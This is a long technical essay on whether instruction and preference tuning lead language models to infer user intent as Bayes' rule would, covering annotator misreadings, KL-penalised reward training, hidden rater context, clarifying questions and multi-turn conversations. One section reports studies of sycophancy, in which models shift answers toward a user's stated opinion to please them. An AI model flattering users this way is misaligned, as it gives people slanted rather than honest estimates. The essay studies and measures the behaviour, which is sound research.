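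Qwen looks like an exception in the earlier study too. Qiu and colleagues asked the models to rate the user's preferences on a scale from 1 to 5, then calculated recommendations from the ratings. For Gemma, the accuracy of these calculated recommendations rose from 48% before tuning to 72% after Bayes tuning. For Qwen, it rose only from 34% to 36%, even though the accuracy of Qwen's own recommendations rose from 37% to 68%. A model can evidently get much better at matching outputs without getting similarly better at reporting the user's preferences.

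The last requirement concerns the step from beliefs to a choice. Tsvilodub and colleagues swapped the averaged activations between the Bayes-tuned and oracle-tuned versions of Gemma. Edits from the Bayes-tuned model raised the oracle-tuned model's score from 0.52 to 0.61, and the reverse edits lowered the Bayes-tuned model's score from 0.77 to 0.61. So the two models differ in what they represent. They probably also differ in how they use it, since the edited oracle-tuned model still scored well below the Bayes-tuned model's original 0.77.

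They then had the exact program choose the flight using the preferences the probes had recovered. This raised agreement with the ideal assistant by only two points, to 86%, for the Bayes-tuned model and by nine points, to 78%, for the oracle-tuned model. The team concludes that oracle tuning leaves a model with information about the user that it doesn't fully use. That may be right, but some of the nine points could come from the change in decision rule, because the program maximizes expected utility, as the ideal assistant does, whereas oracle tuning rewards picking the flight most likely to be the user's favourite. In Qwen, the gains were about the same for both kinds of tuning.

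These results are relevant to the third reading, that the network performs the same computation, but they don't establish it. Another experiment addresses it more directly. A Bayesian program can update its posterior after every round and carry only that forward, or it can combine the evidence from all the rounds at the end, and both methods give the same answer. The team blocked parts of the Bayes-tuned model's attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier text, so that only one of these methods was possible. Agreement fell from 84% to 68% when the model had to combine all the evidence at the end, and to 56% when it had to pass a running result from round to round. The model seems closer to combining the evidence at the end, but it relies on connections that neither method needs.

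The most direct test of the log-loss argument would compare the probability an oracle-tuned model gives each flight with the exact probability that a user will choose it. Neither study does this, although the exact probabilities would be easy to calculate with 624 possible users. A Bayes-tuned model isn't supposed to match this posterior predictive distribution, because its training rewards near certainty about the ideal assistant's recommendation. Tsvilodub and colleagues do compare probabilities, but they use a formula that converts expected utilities into choice probabilities, with a setting adjusted to fit the models.

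### From flight choices to ordinary requests

The tuned models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and nobody has shown whether the advantage of Bayes tuning persists in much larger models or models that reason at length before answering. The preferences cover four features and come from a known grid. Every user applies them perfectly, except in the tests with people and the tests with added noise. The answer is always one of three flights, whereas an assistant's reply can be any text.

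The flight task differs from instruction following mainly in its evidence. Every simulated user asks for help in the same words, so the models can learn about a user only from the user's choices. The task therefore doesn't test whether tuning teaches a model how likely a user with a given intent is to write something like "Make this shorter".

Tests with free-form requests lack an exact Bayesian standard. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) used 400 episodes from the HandMeThat v2 benchmark. In each episode, the model reads a description of a household and a person's actions so far, then a vague instruction such as "hand me the dusty one", and has to identify the right object. With literal instructions, GPT-5 succeeded 81 to 83% of the time, depending on the prompting method. The rate fell to 18% when it had to infer the person's goal from their earlier actions,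 and to 7 or 8% on the hardest episodes, where the ambiguity can't be fully resolved without strong priors about human preferences.

Even a perfect Bayesian would often pick the wrong object on those hardest episodes, and nobody has calculated how often. A score of 8% might therefore reflect poor inference or a lack of evidence. The fall to 18% more strongly suggests poor inference, because the text includes the earlier actions as clues, though it is unclear how far they narrow down the goal.

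One could build the missing standard by following CLIPS, an earlier system that Hosseynzadeh and colleagues describe. CLIPS lists the plans a person might have, uses a language model to score how likely the instruction would be under each plan, and combines these scores with evidence from the person's actions by Bayesian inference. The resulting posterior would be explicit, but its likelihoods would be only as good as the language model's predictions of how people phrase what they want.

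## Whose intent the training data carries

The simulated travellers in the flight experiments chose for themselves, so the tuning data recorded what they wanted. In most instruction datasets, someone other than the user writes the response, so the data reflects the user's intent only as far as the writer guessed it.

### Who writes the response

Customers typed some of the prompts used for InstructGPT into OpenAI's online Playground. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to do their best to infer what the author of a prompt wanted, and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. The contractors couldn't see how a customer would use the answer, and the team acknowledges that their reading may have differed from what the user meant. For the final evaluations, the team told contractors that being helpful to users includes answering "the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked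 it". For borderline cases, though, it told contractors to consider which output they would rather receive themselves, which replaces the user's preference with the contractor's.

An ideal network trained on such data learns the distribution of readings among annotators, which may differ from the posterior over users' intents. An annotator trying to guess correctly will pick the most likely reading. If all annotators do this for "Make this shorter", every recorded response is a half-length text, and the ideal network gives that response a probability of one without learning how often the guess is wrong. The rule about skipping unclear prompts has a similar effect because it removes many requests for which the correct posterior would be spread out.

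Annotators who answer their own prompts know the intent. For the first InstructGPT models, contractors also wrote prompts, some of which included an instruction with several queries and responses by the same person. A model can learn a real posterior over what the writer wanted from such pairs. But the writer made up the intent for the job, and the team asked for diverse tasks, which tends to make the prior more uniform. If A, B and C were equally common in the running example and the likelihoods stayed the same, the posterior probability of C would be 0.417 instead of 0.026. The likelihoods may change too, because someone writing a prompt for a dataset probably explains more than someone in a hurry.

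Language models can also write the data. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists this alongside crowdsourcing as a recent source of instruction datasets. If a model invents a request and then answers it from the words alone, the response carries no user's intent. The network being tuned learns the first model's distribution over responses, including any assumptions about people built into it. Training on generated responses can still be useful. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, language models learned more from an ideal assistant's recommendations than from the users' true choices. But that assistant calculated its recommendations from an explicit model of the users, whereas a language model that writes instruction data has only a learned guess about what users want.

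### When annotators share a misreading

Random annotator errors make the network's probabilities more even but don't change which reading is likeliest, as in Qiu and colleagues' test with random wrong flights. A misreading shared by most annotators makes the wrong reading the likeliest. Suppose 70% of them respond to "Make this shorter" with a one-sentence summary, 28% halve the text and 2% delete the marked passages. The ideal network will reproduce these proportions, and an assistant that acts on the likeliest reading will satisfy about 20% of users instead of 78%.

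The usual measurements won't reveal the problem, so somebody has to ask the users what they want. On new responses from the same annotators, the network's average log loss is 0.68, the lowest possible, but on the responses that users actually want, it is 1.16, which is worse than the 1.10 of a predictor with no information. More data from the same annotators would only make the network reproduce their mistake more closely.

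### How well annotators stand in for users

Annotators are qualified to infer what users want because they speak the same language and have made similar requests themselves. An annotator who reads "Make this shorter" and halves the text has done something like Bayesian inference, with a lifetime of requests as evidence. A network trained on these responses amortizes the annotators' inference, so if they usually judge intent well, the network's responses will usually match what users want too.

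Ouyang and colleagues found some evidence that their contractors' judgments weren't idiosyncratic. The contractors agreed with each other about which output was better 72.6% of the time, and a second group, who had produced no training data, agreed among themselves 77.3% of the time. Reward models, networks trained to predict such judgments, correctly predicted those of contractors left out of their training 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for contractors included in it. However, these figures only compare annotators with other annotators, so a misreading of users' intent that the annotators shared would also produce high agreement.

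*Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) compares annotators with users directly, though on satisfaction with a conversation, not on intent. When two of three outside annotators gave a dialogue the same grade and the third gave a different one, the user's own grade matched the third annotator's in 37% of cases. The share was still about one in three after merging the two highest grades, which people easily confuse.

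Some of that gap is noise, because people also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days and made the same choice in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when the first preference was strong and 58.6% when it was slight. The sample is small and the task is different, but the result suggests that even a perfect stand-in for the user would often seem wrong. Other disagreements have identifiable causes. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traced disagreements between annotators to causes such as format, personal taste, styles of refusal, and responses that suit users with different backgrounds and goals.

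A better test would use raters who are also the users. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports a dataset in which 3,603 people in five countries ranked responses by their own opinion, first for supplied prompts and then for queries they had written. Researchers could show those queries and responses to strangers, compare the strangers' rankings with the writers', and have some writers repeat their rankings to measure the noise. The strangers would probably do well when the request and the attached text contain what they need. They would do worse when the right response depends on a fact about the user's situation, like the emergency contacts of the person who turned on Do Not Disturb.

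### What maximizing a reward does to the posterior

After supervised tuning, many developers train the network to earn a high score from a reward model. The log loss used in supervised tuning is an average over recorded responses, so it penalizes the network for giving a low probability to anything people wrote. Expected reward is an average over the network's own responses, so any probability on a response with less than the highest reward lowers it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the optimum puts all the probability on the single best response. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

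Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting network $\pi_0$, and maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, we can use this formula to rewrite the objective as $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting network as the prior and $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the evidence.

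Suppose supervised tuning has given the network the correct posterior for "Make this shorter", and the reward for each response is the posterior probability that it is what the user wants:

| Training | Half-length text | Single sentence | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning only | 0.777 | 0.197 | 0.026 |
| Reward with β = 1 | 0.864 | 0.122 | 0.014 |
| Reward with β = 0.3 | 0.962 | 0.035 | 0.003 |
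| Reward with β = 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | below 0.001 |

This is a better way to choose a reply than sampling from the posterior, because the assistant nearly always acts on the most likely reading. But the output no longer shows any uncertainty. Someone who sampled a hundred replies would probably see a hundred half-length texts and no sign that one user in five wants something else. That matters if the assistant has to decide whether to ask the user what they want.

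The update counts the wording twice, so 0.999 isn't the probability that the user wants a half-length text. The starting network's output already reflected the wording, and the reward is based on the same wording, so the update counts it again with a weight of $1/\beta$. Korbak and colleagues' result is about updating a network to fit a reward. That calculation has the form of Bayesian inference, but its "evidence" needn't contain new information about the user.

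Raters' mistakes affect the model through the same formula. If the raters had the shared misreading above, and the reward for each response equalled the fraction of them who favoured it, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the probability of a single sentence would rise to 0.944 from 0.197, the correct posterior probability learned in supervised tuning.

All these figures describe an optimum that training may not reach. Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02, and in their reward models the difference between two rewards is the log odds that raters prefer one response to the other. If 80% of raters prefer a response, its reward is 1.39 higher, and the formula multiplies its odds by about $10^{30}$. Actual training presumably stops long before that. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the network has moved a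 certain distance. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if the network can't represent the optimum, a small $\beta$ favours whichever reachable policy earns slightly more reward, even if that policy has lost most of the starting network's variety.

Developers could instead train the model so that its output matches the proportions in raters' preferences, and an 80 to 20 split among raters stays 80 to 20. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proposes doing this by replacing the usual penalty, but recommends it only for prompts without a single correct answer. Requests with several plausible readings would qualify if raters' preferences vary the way users' intents do.

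### Pooling raters who need different things

The calculation above assumes that the reward reflects how many users want each response. Real reward models learn from comparisons by many raters, usually without the raters' identities as input. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model *hidden context*. A rater's intent is hidden context if the prompt doesn't reveal it.

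In their example, a company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, who are mostly from high-income families. One question is whether replies should mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of customers have high incomes and lose 1 unit of usefulness when a reply mentions the grant, which is irrelevant to them, while the other 20% gain 20 units. (These gains and losses are made up.) Mentioning the grant adds 3.2 units of usefulness on average. But a comparison records only which reply a rater preferred, not by how much, and 80% of raters prefer the reply without the grant. The reward model scores that reply higher, and the assistant learns to leave the grant out.

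The paper proves that standard preference learning, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, ranks responses by their *Borda count*. This is a quantity from voting theory, here the average probability that a rater prefers the response to another one:

$$\mathrm{BC}(y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{y' \in \mathcal{A}} P(\text{a rater prefers } y \text{ to } y')$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible responses. The log loss treats the minority differently. A network tuned on replies written for each student individually would mention the grant about 20% of the time. That would still fail most of the students who need it, but the possibility would remain in the output. If a student writes that money is tight, the context is no longer hidden, and either method can learn to respond to it.

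Pooling is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count gives the same ranking as average usefulness if hidden differences affect every response independently and in the same way, as random noise would. The grant example breaks this condition because one response matters enormously to a few people. No method that uses only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average usefulness, so a better algorithm alone won't solve the problem.

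An algorithm can detect that raters differ. The team's alternative estimates a range of scores for each response rather than one. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which. In one version of the method, the responses explained 89% of the variation in estimated scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined. A similarly low figure for the admissions assistant could indicate that customers disagree about the grant, but the company would still have to find out which students need it.

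### Less varied output after training

The formula predicts that preference training narrows a network's output, and some evidence supports this. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) cites studies in which reinforcement learning from human feedback and DPO reduced diversity relative to the base model, and another in which preference learning with a KL penalty amplified dominant preferences. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to narrow output to the expected-reward objective itself, which the KL penalty can counteract but not remove.

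Supervised tuning has no built-in tendency to raise or lower diversity. In the experiments of *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), it raised or lowered models' diversity toward that of the target data, as the log-loss derivation suggests. The same paper cites a finding that some model families nevertheless lose the most diversity during supervised tuning and others during DPO. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), which followed three lines of Olmo 3 models through training, may help explain the difference. Across 13 models and 15 tasks, the same training method had different effects depending on the data used before it. Preventing the reasoning models from writing out their reasoning didn't restore any diversity, so the loss was in the weights. If the writers of a dataset always choose the most likely reading of a request, supervised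 tuning on it will remove variety too.

The diversity of a model's replies is only a rough guide to its uncertainty about intent. A model asked to shorten a text could write a hundred different half-length versions and never a summary. To measure calibration, researchers would have to sort sampled replies by how they interpret the request, then compare the share of each interpretation with the known share of users who intend it, both before and after preference training. The uncertainty might also survive this training in another form, since some studies find that the probabilities models state in words are better calibrated than their token probabilities.

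### When the user's opinion changes the answer

Raters may also reward a reply for agreeing with them. A network trained on such ratings can improve its score by inferring what would please the user, even when the user wants an honest estimate. This kind of flattery is called *sycophancy*. But an opinion can also be evidence, so a model that changes its answer after hearing the user's opinion isn't necessarily being sycophantic. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate sycophancy from a response to evidence by asking a model for the same probability with three prompts: one with no opinion, one with the opinion of a named third party, and one with the same opinion introduced with "I believe". The shift from the first prompt to the second measures how the model responds to someone's opinion in general, and the further shift with the third measures the effect of the opinion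 being the user's.

The questions concerned how conversations would end, whether actions were moral and whether behaviour was acceptable in a given country. All six models in the main comparison, which were small or have since been superseded, moved further toward the opinion when it was the user's than when it was a third party's. The extra shift in log odds ranged from 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 (enough to move a probability from 50% to 52%) to 1.16 for the smallest Llama 3.2 model (enough to move it from 50% to 76%). GPT-4o mini shifted by 0.32 for a third party and only 0.08 more for the user, so most of its movement wasn't specific to the user. The control isn't perfect, because a user may know more about the situation than a stranger with a random name, which would make a larger shift reasonable.

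Atwell and colleagues also compared each probability a model stated with the one Bayes' rule gives from the model's own stated prior and likelihoods. The user's opinion generally increased the error when the model was already overreacting to the evidence, and usually reduced it by accident when the model was underreacting. The measure gives no weight to the opinion itself, so it also counts a justified response to the opinion as an error.

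The team then trained the smallest Llama model to give more consistent probabilities. Supervised tuning on its own most Bayesian answers cut the user-specific shift from 1.16 to 0.12. But the shift toward a third party's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66, so the model still deferred to opinions and had mostly learned to treat the user's like anyone else's. A version of DPO with the more Bayesian of two answers as the preferred one cut the user-specific shift to 0.41. The study doesn't compare models before and after ordinary preference training, so it can't show that such training made them sycophantic. But the DPO result shows that training on ranked pairs can reduce sycophancy when the ranking is based on consistency instead of a rater's approval.

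## Acting on an uncertain reading of the request

An assistant with a perfect posterior over the user's intent still has to decide what to do. After "Make this shorter", it could act on the most likely reading, sample a reading, or ask the user which one is right. The best choice depends on how bad a mistake would be and how much trouble a question would cause, and the log loss includes neither.

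### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose that acting on a wrong reading costs the user 1 and acting on the right one costs nothing. An assistant that halves the text without asking is wrong for 22.3% of users, so its expected loss is 0.223. If it asks first and the user answers truthfully, it always acts on the right reading, but the question takes some of the user's time and patience. Asking is better if the question costs less than 0.223. In general, if a mistake costs $L$ and a question costs $c$, it pays to ask when

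$$c < L\,\big(1 - \max_z P(z \mid x)\big)$$

If halving the text overwrote the user's only copy, the loss $L$ from a mistake might be 10, and asking a question would be worthwhile even if the penalty for asking were 2. If $L$ is 1 but a longer request has already raised the probability of A to 0.99, asking is worthwhile only if the penalty is less than 0.01.

The formula assumes that the answer settles the matter. A yes-or-no question may not, and its value depends on which reading it is about:

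| What the assistant does | Expected loss from wrong readings | Most that the question is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the text without asking | 0.223 | |
| Samples a reading from the posterior | 0.357 | |
| Asks which of the three the user wants | 0 | 0.223 |
| Asks whether a single sentence would do | 0.026 | 0.197 |
| Asks whether to delete only the marked passages | 0.197 | 0.026 |

Asking about deletion is worth little because the answer is nearly always no. The value of each question depends on the posterior, so a model would have almost no reason to ask if preference training had pushed its probability that the user wants a half-length text to 0.999.

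### Why imitating experts doesn't teach a model to ask

In the simulated dataset, the writer of each response knew what the user wanted and never needed to ask, so the data contain half-length texts, single sentences and deletions, but no questions. A network that minimizes the log loss therefore assigns zero probability to a question, however uncertain the posterior is. It samples one reading and responds as if that reading were certain.

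This is the Thompson sampling described earlier, which *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) derives from the formula for the ideal predictor. The strategy makes sense for a gambler with many pulls of a slot machine, because the gambler can use what each pull reveals in later pulls, but a user with a single request may get the wrong document.

An experiment by Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, has the same structure. They trained a small transformer on games in which an expert opens a padlock by flipping 15 switches one at a time. Ten switches have the same correct setting in every game, and the other five vary. The experts know the whole code, so they flip the necessary switches and stop. The transformer can learn the ten fixed settings, but to find the rest it would have to search through 32 combinations,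 and no expert demonstrated a search.

Imitation could teach a model to ask clarifying questions if the demonstrators were as uncertain as the model. An annotator who sees only "Make this shorter" could respond with a question, and the model would learn to ask questions roughly as often as annotators did. But the InstructGPT rule about skipping unclear prompts removes many of the cases where a question would be most useful.

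### Mistaking a guess for evidence

If the conversation continues after a wrong guess, the model may fall into the causal delusion described earlier and treat its own reply as evidence. Ortega and colleagues explain the error with a game in which one box contains a prize and another contains a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows where the prize is and opens that box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but never sees the prize's location beforehand.

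The model predicts the expert perfectly. It gives each box a probability of one half, and after seeing the expert open box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty. When the model chooses instead, it picks a box at random, say box 1, and processes that choice as if the expert had made it. It then predicts a prize with certainty again, although the correct probability is one half.

The two cases differ because the expert's choice depends on where the prize is and the model's choice doesn't. The expert's choice is ordinary evidence, so the model should *condition* on it. The model's own choice is an *intervention* and provides no information about the prize's location. Let $\theta$ stand for what the expert knows and the model doesn't, here that location. After an action $a$, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$ if it is an intervention, and an observation $o$, the two updates are

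$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The intervention formula leaves out $P(a \mid \theta)$, the probability that an expert who knew $\theta$ would have taken this action. The model can still learn from the action's consequences through $P(o \mid \theta, a)$.

The extra factor can outweigh repeated failure. Ortega and colleagues simulated five levers, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. Their expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If a model conditions on its own actions, each pull multiplies the odds that the chosen lever is the best, compared with any other, by 6. If the lever doesn't pay, the odds are divided by 3, so a failed pull still doubles them. In one of three runs, the model pulled the same wrong lever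 19 times out of 20, although it paid only five times. Another run also settled on a wrong lever. When the model treated its pulls as interventions, it ended up mostly pulling the best lever in all three runs.

In the running example, suppose the assistant samples reading B and sends back a single sentence, and the user doesn't object. Users who wanted a sentence fail to object with probability 0.95. For the others the probability is 0.6, since many people don't bother to complain. The correct probability of B is now

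$$\frac{0.197 \times 0.95}{0.197 \times 0.95 + 0.803 \times 0.6} = 0.28$$

In the training data, only users who wanted a single sentence received one. A model that conditions on its own single-sentence reply therefore assigns a probability of 1 to the reading that the user wants a single sentence. It will write another single sentence if the user pastes in a second document, even if the user objected to the first reply.

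Real writers make mistakes, which softens the effect. The last column below assumes that writers produced a single sentence for 90% of the users who wanted one and 5% of those who didn't:

| User's reaction to the single sentence | Correct probability of B | Model conditions on its reply, writers always right | Model conditions on its reply, writers sometimes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No objection | 0.28 | 1 | 0.87 |
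| Objection | 0.03 | 1 | 0.36 |

Ortega and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imagined fast-food assistant, without testing a real language model. The assistant claims that cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a customer's correction that the menu has tacos instead, and repeats its original answer when asked again.

### When the error disappears

Conditioning on the model's own reply does little harm if the user's words already make the intent clear. For the request "Make this shorter so that it fills half the space", both formulas give A nearly all the probability. Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be negligible in many domains where observations are this informative.

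The error also vanishes if the writers had no more information than the model has, because $P(a \mid \theta)$ is then the same for every $\theta$ and cancels out. In instruction tuning, a network can learn from responses what users want only if the writers knew more than the request reveals, but that same knowledge makes the network's own replies look like evidence of what the user wants.

A larger network or more data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the network already predicts its data correctly. The markers that separate the assistant's words from the user's don't solve the problem either, because an informed writer produced everything after the assistant's marker in the training data.

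Ortega and colleagues propose *counterfactual teaching*. The model predicts the expert's action, then samples and takes its own action. An expert who knows $\theta$ reveals what they would have done, and the log loss is computed on the model's prediction of the expert's action. The episode continues from the model's action, so the model learns that its own actions carry no information about $\theta$. For example, a user might say "Make this shorter" and want a text half as long. If the model sends a single sentence, someone who knows what the user wants would have to let that reply stand, then supply the right one. A file of finished conversations can't provide this, because once the model's reply differs from the recorded one, the rest of the conversation no longer fits. Ortega and colleagues describe learning from such files as an open problem.

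Douglas and colleagues retrained their transformer on its own padlock games, with each game labelled according to whether the padlock had opened. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and true chances of success fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but the model's success rate at finding the right code barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%. Retraining had mostly removed the model's false confidence without teaching it to search. Douglas and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback corrects language models in a similar way, though they tested only small games. Such feedback could correct a model's false confidence about user intent only if it reflects what the user wanted.

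### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Early guesses also cause trouble later in experiments with real assistants. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* tested 15 models on 600 instructions from six kinds of task, including programming and arithmetic. The team split each instruction into pieces. For example, a problem about how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs, some of which melt, became an opening question and four facts. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn until the model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out.

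The models performed on average 39% worse when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. When they received the same pieces listed in a single message, they kept 95% of their original performance, so rewording the instruction as pieces explains little of the loss. o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before answering, did about as badly as the other models.

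The team attributes the drop largely to models proposing a complete answer before they have the facts, then relying on it too much. The scores fit this explanation. Performance in a model's better runs (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, but the gap between its better and worse runs on the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points. A model that guesses early and sticks to its guess would do well when the guess was right and badly otherwise. As a further check, the team had two models translate a document that arrived two sentences at a time. The models did about as well as with the whole document, presumably because later sentences rarely change the translation of earlier ones.

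In another test, the user ended the conversation by repeating all the pieces in one message. This raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59.1% to 76.6%, but the model averaged 90.9% when it received the pieces in one message with no prior conversation. The earlier conversation, which included the model's own replies, evidently still lowered its score.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, give a different explanation. They use the same mixture as the log-loss derivation to separate inferring the intent from carrying out the task. They argue that users leave out so much that the intent stays uncertain, and the model falls back on a prior fitted to the average user. A larger model only fits this prior more closely, so they conclude that neither scale nor better training alone can solve the problem. Their evidence is that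 the relative loss in the earlier study is "remarkably constant" across models, at about 60%.

That figure is the share of performance the models kept, not the share they lost. The share kept ranged from 50% to 66%, so the loss varied more than "constant" suggests. In their own results, Liu and colleagues report an average of 92.7% for GPT-5.2 on complete instructions, but its four task scores average about 91%. This smaller discrepancy makes little difference to the drop they found, since the model scored only 48.5% when the instructions came in pieces.

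Missing information can explain a bad first guess, but not a wrong answer at the end of the conversation. By then the user has revealed every piece, and models do well when they get the same pieces in one message. Even if every model showed the same drop in performance, that wouldn't show that training can't help, because models trained in similar ways may all have learned to make the same mistake.

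Liu and colleagues' remedy also suggests that the information was available. Before the assistant answered, they had a language model rewrite the conversation as one complete request, using only the conversation and general rules derived from five examples per task. Scores rose by 20 to 24 points on average for the three models they tested. One rule was to collect the details the user had given and ignore the assistant's replies, which is close to dropping $P(a \mid \theta)$ from the update.

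Their account is more convincing for the start of a conversation, when the prior determines the first guess. They also point out that the simulated users let wrong assumptions pass, and that models often take a user's next message as confirmation. In the running example, if users never object, their silence carries no information, and the probability of B should stay at 0.197 instead of rising to 0.28.

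### How much a model's own replies matter

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) directly tested how a model's earlier replies affect its final answer. They took finished conversations from the same benchmark, replaced every reply before the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, the average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577. Splitting the instructions had lowered these models' scores by about 0.19 on average, so removing their replies recovered roughly a seventh of the loss. In a subset of 264 conversations, the gain was the same when the team repeated "Acknowledged" to match the length of the original replies, so the shorter context doesn't explain the gain.

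The small average combines larger effects in opposite directions. Scores rose by 0.22 on tasks that call software functions and fell by 0.13 on programming, where an earlier draft may contain useful work. On the tasks with right or wrong answers, 51% of the conversations that had failed now succeeded, and 15% of those that had succeeded now failed. Some of these changes are probably due to chance. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 of their most influential edits to single replies, only 72% had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

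Replacing a reply also removes any question it contained, which can leave the user's answer without context. The experiment therefore can't isolate the error that Ortega and colleagues describe, but it does show that a model's own replies often lead it into errors. Much of the remaining loss probably occurs because models have difficulty combining facts from separate messages. Repeating all the pieces at the end recovered about half of GPT-4o's loss, though it also gave the model another attempt.

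Splitting the instructions still lowers the scores of newer models, by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.164 for Grok 4.5, compared with 0.193 for GPT-4o. These smaller drops are weak evidence about the effect of scale, because the models also differ in how their developers trained them.

### Training models to wait or ask

Preference training can discourage clarifying questions if raters judge only the next reply. A half-length text satisfies 78% of users immediately, while users who are asked a question have to answer it before they can be satisfied. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) cites earlier work for the view that rewarding the immediate reply reinforces premature answers.

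Developers can reward a model for abstaining or asking a question instead of guessing. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL with Verifiable Accuracy* (2025) uses reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers and for abstaining, and reports large improvements on all four tasks it tested. If a correct reply to "Make this shorter" earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a model gains by asking only if a question earns more than 0.777. A much larger reward would lead the model to ask even when the intent is clear.

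Chen and colleagues train models in two stages. They first fine-tune a model on conversations in which the assistant waits or asks for a specific missing detail, then answers once it has everything. In the second stage, the original model sees the full request in one message, while the model in training sees it spread over a conversation that includes its own earlier replies. Training brings the latter model's token probabilities for the final answer closer to the original model's.

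| Model | One message, before training | Separate messages, before training | Separate messages, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2% | 39.2% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5% | 44.7% | 71.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.0% | 58.9% | 78.7% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2% | 54.4% | 77.1% |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4% | 61.2% | 82.4% |

*Accuracy on arithmetic problems, from Chen and colleagues.*

The training closed 75 to 100% of the gap without making any model larger. This is strong evidence against Liu and colleagues' claim that better training can't solve the problem, at least for arithmetic with cooperative simulated users. However, the training also lowered the smallest model's accuracy on problems given in one message from 60.2% to 52.6%.

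Llama 3.1 8B reached 55.6% after the first stage. The second stage raised this to 60.0% with prewritten replies in the conversation, and to 71.7% with replies the model had generated itself. In the latter case, as in counterfactual teaching, the model learned to answer correctly after its own earlier replies.

But this training doesn't teach a model to weigh the drawbacks of asking a question. An arithmetic problem with a missing number has no justified answer, and the simulation doesn't penalize the model for waiting for the number. After "Make this shorter", an assistant can write a reply that satisfies 78% of users without asking anything, so whether it should ask depends on how annoying the question would be and how much damage a wrong guess would do. To teach that judgement, developers would have to penalize the model for each question, and vary both that penalty and the penalty for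 a wrong guess across the training conversations.

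## Requests that are rare in training

In the running example, only 2% of users want just the marked passages deleted, and an assistant will often fail them. Sometimes their request doesn't make clear what they want, and no assistant could do better without asking. At other times the request is clear but the network misinterprets it. Only the second kind of failure is evidence against the claim that the network approximates Bayes' rule.

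### Vague requests and misread requests

After "Make this shorter", even an exact Bayesian program gives intent C a probability of only 0.026 and halves the text. Now suppose that the user types "Delete only the passages I marked". One in five of the users who want C would choose these words, compared with one in 10,000 of those who want A or B, who might type them by mistake. The posterior becomes

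$$P(C \mid x) = \frac{0.02 \times 0.2}{0.02 \times 0.2 + 0.98 \times 0.0001} = 0.976$$

The wording is 2,000 times as probable under C as under A or B, which outweighs the prior odds of 49 to 1 against C. A network that still halves the text has made an *approximation error*, because applying Bayes' rule to the same prior and wording gives a different answer.

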